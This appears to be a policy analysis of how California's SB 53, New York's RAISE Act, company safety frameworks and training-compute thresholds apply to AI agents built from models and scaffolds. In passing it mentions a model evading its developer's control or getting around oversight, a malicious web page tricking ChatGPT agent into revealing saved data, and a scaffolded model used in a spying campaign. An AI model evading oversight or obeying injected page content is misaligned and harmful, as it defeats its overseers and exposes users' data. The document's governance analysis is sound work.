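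The laws cover catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

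### Later training counts, but scaffolds don't

Both laws count later training towards the threshold. A model's total is

C = C₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …

where C₀ is the computing power for the original training run and each c is the computing power for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, followed by 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and becomes a frontier model.

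As in the EU, scaffolds and inference compute don't count toward this total. An automated search for a better scaffold can use a lot of computing power, but if it doesn't change the weights, it probably doesn't count either, because the threshold is based on how a model was trained. This is less certain because neither law defines "material modifications".

Unlike the EU's guidelines, the two laws have no separate threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. The computing power used in the original training counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, so even a lightly fine-tuned copy of a frontier model may be a frontier model. But a person is a frontier developer only if they have "used, or intend[] to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. On the most natural reading, a start-up that fine-tunes a rented or downloaded model would be a frontier developer only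 if it used, or planned to use, that much computing power itself.

Neither law's definitions mention tools, scaffolds or AI agents, but they define deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with "other software". They also exclude from catastrophic risk any harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm".

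Many agents remain relevant to the law despite this exclusion. If an agent breaks into a power company's computers and the agent's model planned the attack, the model materially contributed to the harm, even if someone other than the model's developer wrote the scaffold. A model also needs a scaffold to carry out a cyberattack, so a developer can hardly assess the risks in SB 53 without considering agents. However, the law doesn't require developers to test their models with tools attached.

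Both laws also define an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and generates outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. That definition could describe a whole agent, and the EU's Act uses similar words to define an AI system. *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047* (2024) criticised the same wording in an earlier California bill, arguing that it described a system rather than a model and that the bill should say so.

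Even if a court read the definition this broadly, the start-up would have no duties, because it trained nothing. But the model's developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and a much stronger agent built on old weights might qualify. The developer's own framework must explain how it decides when a modification is substantial, so the developer is the first to decide whether such an agent counts.

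### Earlier bills covered more

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) dealt with scaffolds explicitly. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and to some expensive fine-tuned versions of them. It also covered "derivatives" of these models, which included a copy "combined with other software".

The bill defined a post-training modification as any change to a model's capabilities, including by giving it tools or data, removing its safeguards or building it into other software. Before training began, the developer had to have a written procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The procedure had to describe in detail how it assessed the risks of post-training modifications, so the tests had to account for changes such as adding a browser or a command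 line to a model.

SB 1047 still wouldn't have regulated the start-up. The bill defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one at great expense, so the duty to consider other people's scaffolds would have fallen on the company that made the weights. The developer also wouldn't have been responsible for harm caused by combining its model with other software, unless the model had materially contributed to what that software could do.

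Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the size and cost of models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He then convened a working group on frontier models, whose advice shaped SB 53 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The new law kept SB 1047's compute threshold but dropped the requirement to test for scaffolds.

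New York's law changed in a similar way. As first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required developers to test whether a model could become more dangerous if someone modified it, combined it with other software or ran it with more computing power. The computing power test would have covered inference compute, which few laws mention. The 2026 amendment repealed this version before it took effect.

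| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as first passed (replaced) | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations |
| Must tests consider added software? | Yes, including tools | Yes | No explicit requirement |
| Must tests consider more inference compute? | Not named | Yes | No explicit requirement |
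| May a developer release a model with an unreasonable risk of disaster? | No | No | No general ban, but it must follow its own framework |
| Does the developer's own use count? | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly through its framework and reports to the state |

Late amendments made SB 53 milder before it passed. According to a California Legislature analysis, they reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosure requirements. The state now receives confidential summaries of those assessments instead.

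### South Korea's threshold for systems

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, shows that what a law measures can matter more than whether it says "model" or "system". Its safety duties apply to AI systems whose cumulative training computation passes a threshold. The government set the threshold at 10^26 operations and added conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or rights.

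Although an agent is a system, improving its scaffold can't push it over a threshold that measures only training. The Act's other strict rules, for "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare and hiring, depend on the system's purpose, so an agent could come under them whatever model it runs on.

### No federal replacement so far

Congress had not replaced the state laws by early December 2026. In August, a tracker of selected AI legislation from the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent. In December, Smith and colleagues (2026) still described a patchwork of state rules in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. They thought the new Congress, with Democrats in control of both chambers from January, could set a federal standard.

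The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws. The law firm Proskauer describes a December 2025 executive order on the subject and a March 2026 White House framework that asked Congress to pass a law by the end of the year. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but an act of Congress could end California's rules under SB 53, which gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it.

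The most developed proposal is the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Its main concession to industry is a three-year preemption of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would change little for agents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's frontier provisions closely follow SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill. Most companies that deploy AI would fall outside the draft's direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

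The pre-emption could still matter for agents, because it could remove state rules on AI products as well as on frontier models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judges that it would do more harm than good as written because it pre-empts state AI laws so broadly.

### What would trigger Amodei's proposal?

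Anthropic's chief executive has asked Congress for stricter rules. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Training compute would most likely determine when the rules apply. Anthropic's June framework for Congress would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold (Quartz, 2026). The November outline's limit on self-improvement also depends on models, since a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A much better scaffold for an existing model would not obviously start a new waiting period.

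A California bill introduced in December 2026 has a similar rule, with a more exact starting point. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the largest developers could not use a frontier model to automate their AI research for a set period after its weights last changed. A developer could wait out that period and then give the model a much better research scaffold without having to wait again. A separate limit in the bill would count the computing power a developer uses to run AI agents for research, and so would cover some of what the waiting period misses.

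### Safety policies that companies write themselves

SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on frontier AI frameworks, documents in which developers explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The laws list the topics a framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment and internal use. Developers decide what to say on each topic, but a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined.

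The exact wording of a framework therefore matters for agents. A company that promises to repeat its tests whenever it gives a model powerful new tools could break the law by skipping them, while one that promises only to test new models can release the same tools without violating its framework. A company can also revise a promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do.

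Vague wording weakened many policies, which said the company "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, or would act "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker over time without clear justification. They note that it is legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework under SB 53. They also list improved scaffolding as a reason a company might need new safeguards even if its model hasn't changed.

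The three leading American developers have handled that possibility differently. They revise their policies often, so the 2025 versions may no longer be in force.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was the most explicit about agents. It called for an assessment of every new frontier model that OpenAI planned to release and of any agentic system that substantially advanced the frontier of capability, including significant agents that OpenAI used only internally. A major change in how OpenAI offered an existing model could also require a new assessment, for example if new features made the earlier one out of date. So a new scaffold could trigger an assessment even if the model stayed the same. Testers had to approximate what a capable misuser could achieve, using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refused.

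Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better training methods). It also required one once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Better scaffolds could therefore contribute to a new assessment, but no single scaffold would trigger one immediately. Testers had to allow for the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. The policy's safeguards covered employees as well as customers. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with one that relies on regular risk reports.

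Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, was closer to a rule for models alone. It called for a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and another if a later version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. An agent that combined an unchanged model with new software didn't clearly fit either description. The tests did use scaffolds, to reflect the systems people were likely to build. The revision also extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses, because a model that can speed up AI research may be dangerous before its release.

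### OpenAI's decision about ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a decision about safeguards for ChatGPT agent when it released the product in July 2025. ChatGPT agent combined the web browsing of Operator and the research abilities of deep research, both earlier agents, and added a command line and connections to services such as email.

OpenAI chose to treat ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, according to the system card, its safety report on the product. Under the company's framework, this level means a system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm with a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI didn't have definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it applied the associated safeguards as a precaution. These safeguards included monitoring conversations for dangerous biological content and acting against the accounts of people who misused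 the product. Three months earlier, OpenAI had concluded that its models o3 and o4-mini did not reach the High level in any category.

OpenAI also made decisions that concerned only the scaffold. It released the agent with ChatGPT's memory feature turned off, because a malicious web page could have tricked the agent into revealing saved information. It also required the agent to get the user's confirmation before some consequential actions, such as purchases. Testing the weights alone would not have shown whether these precautions were necessary.

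But ChatGPT agent isn't a clear example of a scaffold triggering an assessment, because OpenAI had also trained a new model to use the tools. Even a framework that covered only new models would have required an assessment. The example still shows that a developer can choose to assess and restrict an agent as a whole product, though this was relatively easy for OpenAI, which controlled the model, the scaffold and the service.

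### The three cases

The start-up trained no frontier model, so it has no obligations under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, even if its scaffold makes the agent much better at breaking into computers. The model's developer must have a framework and have published a transparency report when it released the model. But no one has to publish a new report when the start-up improves its scaffold, even if it does so every week.

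If the agent caused a disaster to which the model contributed materially, the developer would have to report it to California within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours after the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has occurred. The start-up has no duty to report, though both states must let any member of the public do so. The developer may find out sooner if it monitors its customers' requests closely. Other laws, such as those against hacking, still apply to the start-up.

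**An individual with a downloaded model.** The individual has no duties either, because running a public scaffold or fine-tuning at home takes far fewer than 10^26 operations. Publishing the weights counts as deploying the model, so the developer must then release a transparency report, and a large developer must include its assessment of catastrophic risk. That may be the only risk assessment anyone in the chain has to make. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations isn't a frontier model, so neither law requires even that assessment, although the EU would presume that the model has systemic risk.

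American state law is clearer than the EU's AI Act about agents that a company uses only internally. The Act's model rules apply when a company places a model on the market. California's definition of a frontier developer depends on training, so it covers a developer that never sells access to its model. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

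The developer chooses that schedule in California, while in New York the state has to agree to it. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so it might not cover a model that a company develops and uses entirely in California.

These duties apply to whatever assessments the company makes. SB 53 doesn't explicitly require a new assessment when a research scaffold improves. The public never sees the summaries, and internal use requires no transparency report because it doesn't count as deployment. Employees may therefore be an important source of information for the state. SB 53 protects those who work on safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or a violation of the law.

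### The case for regulating a few developers

The California Legislature defended this design in the text of SB 53, which aims to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A frontier developer already has safety researchers, access to the weights and large amounts of computing power for tests. A start-up with ten employees may have none of these, and an individual certainly doesn't. A rule for scaffolds would also have to cover many thousands of people who can change their software in an afternoon.

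The design also had a better chance of becoming law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with international approaches, finds that the strictest bills failed, while more modest ones that matched what companies already did were enacted. A law that requires developers to publish and follow a framework gives the public something it wouldn't otherwise have, even if the framework is weaker than the test procedure in SB 1047.

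The person who makes an agent more dangerous may have no duty to examine it, and the developer that has the duty may not know the agent exists. Developers can partly make up for this by testing their models with strong scaffolds and leaving a safety margin, but under the current laws, how much they do depends mostly on what they are willing to promise in their frameworks.

New York and California could ask for more without creating new duties for start-ups. New York's office for frontier AI may adopt rules and consider further reporting requirements. It might, for example, ask developers which scaffolds they used in their tests. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the way California implements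 its law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

However, the Department's instructions favour keeping a measure like training compute. The Department has to aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before it trains or deploys a model whether the law will apply. Nobody can know at that point what scaffolds other people will write for the model a year later.

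## Do training-compute thresholds still pick out the systems that matter?

Much of the appeal of compute thresholds is that a developer can work out a model's training compute before training it. But a threshold is useful only if training compute is a good guide to which systems could do serious harm. Longer agent runs, better tools and more elaborate scaffolds all make it a worse guide, and researchers disagree about how much worse.

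### The argument for thresholds

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made a detailed case for using training compute in regulation. It rests on four main premises:

1. Training compute predicts capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular patterns in which a model's loss falls as its training compute grows, and models with a lower loss usually do better on practical tasks.
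2. Capability predicts risk. A more capable model can do more for someone who misuses it. More people also come to rely on it, so its mistakes do more damage.
3. Developers can measure training compute before they release a model.
4. Few firms can afford large amounts of it, so a threshold spares start-ups and universities.

Training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can defend itself.

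The third premise holds up well for an honest developer. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A developer chooses both before training starts. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, for example, takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Outsiders have more trouble checking the figure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on what companies report, and none has an independent technical way to verify it.

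The fourth premise is getting weaker. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at about $7 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. They also cited an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost about $3 million by the end of 2026. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and none above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

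Governments can deal with falling costs by raising the threshold. If the first premise fails, the problem is harder to fix, because no threshold would separate more capable systems from less capable ones.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer can get better answers by training a larger model or by letting a smaller one work for longer, either with more reasoning before each answer or with many attempts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a rough measure of capability that includes both:

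capability ≈ a · log(training compute) + b · log(inference compute)

where a and b are weights. If a developer cuts training compute tenfold, it has to multiply inference compute by 10^(a/b) to get the same capability.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds in *Trading off compute in training and inference* that this exchange rate depends on the technique and the field. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, uses that analysis to estimate that multiplying inference compute by 10 improves performance as much as multiplying pre-training compute by 3 to 10. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

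Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute per request can make up for training with about 100 times less compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26, which is ten times the EU's threshold. But they think few companies would do this just to avoid regulation, because every request would cost far more to serve.

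In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) measured the trade-off between training and inference compute in newer models. The project was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose governance team has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and it would be much less effective if people could compensate by running smaller models for longer.

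Ruiloba Portilla grouped published test results by training compute and averaged the ten best runs at each level of token use. The comparison used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70% on the whole test, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. The ratio is

1,600,000 / 111,300 ≈ 14.4

which is 1.16 orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but that would be a factor of 25. The correction makes the exchange somewhat cheaper than the article suggests, though both figures fall within the range of one to two orders of magnitude that it cites from earlier work.

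The exchange is probably cheaper still in computing power, because tokens from a smaller model take less computation. In the most efficient training, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square root of training compute. The larger models would then have about √10, or 3.2, times as many parameters and need about 3.2 times as much computation per token. The smaller models would therefore use

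14.4 / 3.2 ≈ 4.5

times as much inference compute, not 14.4 times. This is only a rough estimate, since real models depart from the efficient ratio and companies rarely disclose their training compute. The groups also mix models from different dates, so newer training methods could explain part of the gap.

### Where the exchange stops

Extra inference compute eventually stops helping. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off at high token counts for models from every period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* finds that inference compute can substitute for training compute only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Pistillo and Villalobos put the usual limit at about a thousand times the normal inference compute. In maths and coding, they think the substitution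 works up to 100,000 or a million times the normal amount, which reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

Small models also benefit less from extra tokens on hard tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from a given increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. The evidence is limited because it covers only two models, but it suggests that a small model can catch up on easier tasks and fall further behind on harder ones.

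The point where scores level off isn't fixed, though. Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models can generally use more tokens before their scores peak. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling with a checker, which can turn a tiny chance of success into near certainty if the checker is reliable. In McFadyen and colleagues' hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Developers also have more computing power for such runs. The capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page from November 2026.

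### Ord's analysis of inference scaling

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 because it uses 10,000 times as much inference compute. That is four tenfold increases, each worth 3 to 10 times as much training compute by Ord's own estimate, so together they are worth between

3⁴ = 81 and 10⁴ = 10,000

times as much. The example needs a factor of 1,000, which is within this range. But it also needs the exchange to hold over four orders of magnitude, further than most of the evidence supports outside maths and coding. Ord acknowledges that performance often levels off, but notes that companies keep finding ways to delay this. OpenAI's o3, for instance, could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

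Ord expects people to use very large amounts of inference compute for a few important tasks at first. A company with millions of users can't use 100,000 times the normal compute on every request, but someone who needs a single answer might. Training-compute thresholds are therefore least reliable for rare, high-stakes misuse, such as an attempt to get information for a weapon, where the cost per answer hardly matters.

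Ord became less critical of thresholds during 2025. In an earlier version of the analysis, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord warned that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach". By October, Ord wrote that it complicates thresholds but doesn't necessarily mean that governments should abandon them. Large models benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be ones trained with a lot of compute.

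Developers can also use inference compute during training. They let a model work on problems for a long time, train a new model to give equally good answers quickly, and repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. After three days of training, it beat an earlier version that had defeated a world champion by 100 games to zero. Ord was unsure whether the method would work for language models.

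Inference during training counts as training compute, so this method wouldn't by itself keep a model under a threshold. Ord worries that a company could make its best model much more capable and use it only internally, without anyone outside knowing.

### What a single total leaves out

In a 2025 article with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI described three problems with policies based on training compute. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute and was a reasonable guide to capability. Developers have since found many other ways to use compute.

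One problem is that some kinds of training improve a model far more than others for the same amount of compute. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, while o1-high, a version of its first reasoning model, scored 77%. Epoch AI estimates that the additional training behind o1-high took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. The comparison is imperfect, because o1-high also reasons for longer before it answers, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o.

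The total can also leave out compute that matters. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train the teacher and 5 × 10^24 to train the student. Epoch AI notes that policies typically count only the student's training, even though much of what the student can learn depends on the teacher. The student would therefore fall below the EU's threshold. The compute for training reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, also goes uncounted.

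Finally, what people can do with a model depends on its tools, scaffold and inference budget. Epoch AI's examples include Claude Code and o3, which scores higher with tools. This is the problem most specific to agents. A better formula for training compute could give more weight to reasoning training or include the teacher model's compute, but it still wouldn't account for a scaffold that someone else writes after the model's release.

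Epoch AI doesn't dismiss compute thresholds. Training compute is roughly known in advance, can be audited afterwards and is comparable between companies, and the most capable models will probably continue to need a lot of it. A threshold could therefore help identify which models deserve scrutiny, even if it doesn't predict exactly what they can do. But Epoch AI warns that thresholds may become less reliable for this purpose if the compute that regulators count accounts for a shrinking share of what makes models capable.

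### The best score for a given amount of compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, provide some of the best evidence in favour of the first premise. They collected benchmark scores for about 5,000 models and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute exceed. This serves as a practical upper limit, less sensitive to freak results than the single highest score. They fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

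q(C) = y₀ + L · σ(a + β · log₁₀ C)

C is the pre-training compute, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The curve therefore starts near y₀ and levels off near y₀ + L, while a and β determine where it rises and how steeply. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimated limit is 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge), and 54% on the hardest level of MATH (a maths benchmark).

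Zhang and colleagues tested whether the limits last by fitting the curves to older models and checking them against newer ones. If a limit is stable, about 98% of newer models should score below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of that figure. The limits also held for most tasks when the team tested models released up to March 2026. Post-training methods changed a great deal in those years, so critics of thresholds might have expected the limits to hold less well.

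Maths was the main exception. In a separate analysis by size and date, the estimated limit for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the MATH problems between the earliest and latest models in the data, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. With better training, a small model can apparently learn to solve maths problems, but it still can't store as much knowledge as a large one.

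These results support thresholds for models more than for agents. The team tested all its models in the same standard way, without the tools and long runs an agent might have. The curves therefore show how much a developer can gain from changing the later training of θ, but not how much other people can gain from changing Σ. A search tool could supply some of the knowledge that a small model lacks. Maths answers are often easy to check, so extra inference compute may help most with maths, where training compute is already the worst guide. Zhang and colleagues add that a new kind of training or model design could raise any of the limits.

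### Gains that testing before release can miss

Goemans and colleagues extend the criticism from compute thresholds to all rules and company policies that depend on what a model can do. Such rules and policies work best when the developer can find a model's dangerous capabilities and reduce them before release. Goemans and colleagues argue that this is getting harder because of "non-model gains", improvements that don't come from pre-training or standard post-training. They focus on three kinds.

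**Inference gains** come from using more compute when the model runs. Goemans and colleagues cite Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own attempts. Such gains weaken testing in two ways. Someone who gets past a proprietary model's safeguards may use more inference compute than the testers did and find abilities the testers missed. Or they could use an open-weight model, whose safeguards are easier to remove, and make up for its weaker training with longer runs. Much of current safety policy assumes that closed models stay well ahead of open ones, and inference gains narrow that lead.

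**Systems gains** come from scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Most products built on a model don't make it more dangerous, and developers can include the common techniques in their tests. But a few systems can do much more than the model could before, and the developer may not find the best scaffold before release. Outside teams have built agents that help find software flaws, and in 2025 a state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code for a spying campaign. A good scaffold often costs little compared with training a model, and anyone can copy a published design. Better models also make more complicated scaffolds workable, so testers have more scaffolds to consider with each release.

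**Asset gains** come from restricted data or equipment, which the developer can't include in its own tests. Davidson and colleagues found a case in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. But few organisations hold such assets, and many of those that do are governments, so asset gains are a narrower problem than gains from a scaffold that anyone can download.

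Developers can also allow for some of these gains better than others. Goemans and colleagues think forecasts are most promising for inference gains, because performance often follows a regular curve as compute increases. Systems gains are harder to extrapolate, since a new scaffold design can appear without warning. Even the current effect of restricted assets is hard to measure. A safety margin based on a curve of inference compute would therefore cover only some of the gains.

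### Does the base model still set the limit?

The main objection to this argument is that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Ruiloba Portilla found that more training compute raised scores at every token budget, and most of the striking demonstrations of agents used models at or near the frontier. If the objection is right, regulators who monitor the most capable models will also be monitoring the most dangerous agents.

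Goemans and colleagues accept much of this but answer that non-model gains let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the best models still set the maximum. Suppose a model with no enhancements needs D FLOP of training to carry out some dangerous task. If a scaffold and longer runs help as much as multiplying training compute by g, a model can do the task once its own training compute C satisfies

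C ≥ D / g

With D = 10^26 and no enhancements (g = 1), only models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP are dangerous in this way. With g = 30, that minimum falls to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest models are still the most capable, but many more models can now do the task, and people can download some of them.

A compute threshold T covers every model that could do the task only if

T ≤ D / g

In this invented example, the EU's threshold of 10^25 would work as long as enhancements were worth no more than a factor of 10. California's threshold of 10^26 would leave no room for enhancements. In reality, D is unknown, and g differs from task to task and stops growing at some point. But the formula shows why the objection isn't decisive, since the number of models below the threshold that could do serious harm can grow even if the base model limits what every agent does.

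How well training-compute thresholds pick out the systems that matter depends on the kind of harm. If only the best system in the world could carry out a harmful task, a rule for the largest models covers the main danger. If a criminal group could do serious damage with an agent well behind the frontier, the number of people with access to such agents matters more.

### Thresholds as a first filter

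Heim and Koessler propose using a compute threshold as an initial filter to identify models that regulators and developers should examine more closely. They don't propose using compute alone to decide how dangerous a model is or which safeguards it needs. Capability tests and risk assessments would determine most of the safeguards. They compare the threshold to US environmental rules under which a certain concentration of a contaminant triggers a fuller assessment.

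Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) point out in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that a compute threshold can include harmless models and leave out dangerous ones. Testing a harmless model takes some of its developer's time and money, but leaving out a dangerous one may mean that nobody tests it. It therefore makes sense to set the threshold low and accept some unnecessary testing. Meyers and colleagues presume that EU lawmakers did this on purpose, but add that concern about Europe's competitiveness may now make policymakers less willing to accept the extra testing.

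With a fixed threshold, both kinds of mistake become more common over time. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models pass 10^25 FLOP. As training methods, scaffolds and inference improve, more models below the threshold gain dangerous capabilities. Raising the threshold would reduce unnecessary tests but leave out more of the dangerous models, and lowering it would do the opposite.

The EU's power to designate a model below the threshold could correct some mistakes, but only if regulators know which models to examine. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that the system implicitly depends on the leading companies being few and already known to the authorities. That worked well while capability came mainly from huge training runs, because few companies could carry them out and they left visible traces, such as large chip purchases. If many smaller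 developers can reach the same level in other ways, regulators will have more trouble finding them.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that thresholds are useful for screening models at the training stage but don't govern what happens afterwards. That seems right for the start-up with a bug-fixing agent. It rents a frontier model that is probably above the threshold, so the threshold identifies the model but doesn't account for the scaffold.

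A compute threshold can also pick out an agent that a developer uses only inside the company, because a leading developer's new model will usually be well above any current threshold. But the law may not apply before release, and people outside the company may not learn about the model. A different measure of capability wouldn't solve either problem.

A compute threshold can completely miss an individual with a downloaded model. If the model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, it is below the thresholds in the EU, California and New York, no matter how good its scaffold is or how long it runs. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the model will stay well behind larger ones on tasks that depend mostly on stored knowledge, unless its tools can find what it lacks. The gap may be much smaller on tasks where software can check each attempt, as it often can in programming. A law that relies on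 the threshold alone wouldn't require anyone to measure the gap.

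## What could rules attach to instead?

Lawmakers could attach duties to the assembled agent, the company behind it, the agent's autonomy, the software that grants its permissions, or the cloud provider whose computers run it. Most of these would add to existing rules for models. Only the company-based proposal is meant to replace training compute as the main trigger.

### The assembled agent

A law could apply whenever a scaffold makes an agent markedly more capable than the model inside it. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) consider something similar for the EU, a new legal category of general-purpose AI agents ("GPAI agents") that are versatile enough to be the basis for many products. Whoever assembled such an agent would become its provider, with duties like those of a model provider. An assessment of the agent would cover how safely it uses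 tools, where its autonomy ends, and how an error could spread through a long series of actions.

One of their examples is a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops and tablets worldwide. It doesn't fit any of the AI Act's high-risk categories, and its model might have been trained with too little compute to count as a systemic risk. A faulty update could still disable a huge number of computers, and the Act might not require anyone to assess that risk beforehand.

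The category that Hacker and Holweg describe depends on an agent's versatility and reach, not on a measured gain in capability. A law based on the gain would have to define "markedly". To measure the gain, a regulator could run the same model in the product and in a public reference scaffold, such as a bare loop with a command line, using the same tasks and token budget. The table shows three ways to express the difference, using invented success rates.

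| Reference scaffold | Product | Points gained | Odds of success multiplied by | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 4 | 3.1 | 4% |
| 20% | 45% | 25 | 3.3 | 31% |
| 93% | 95% | 2 | 1.4 | 29% |

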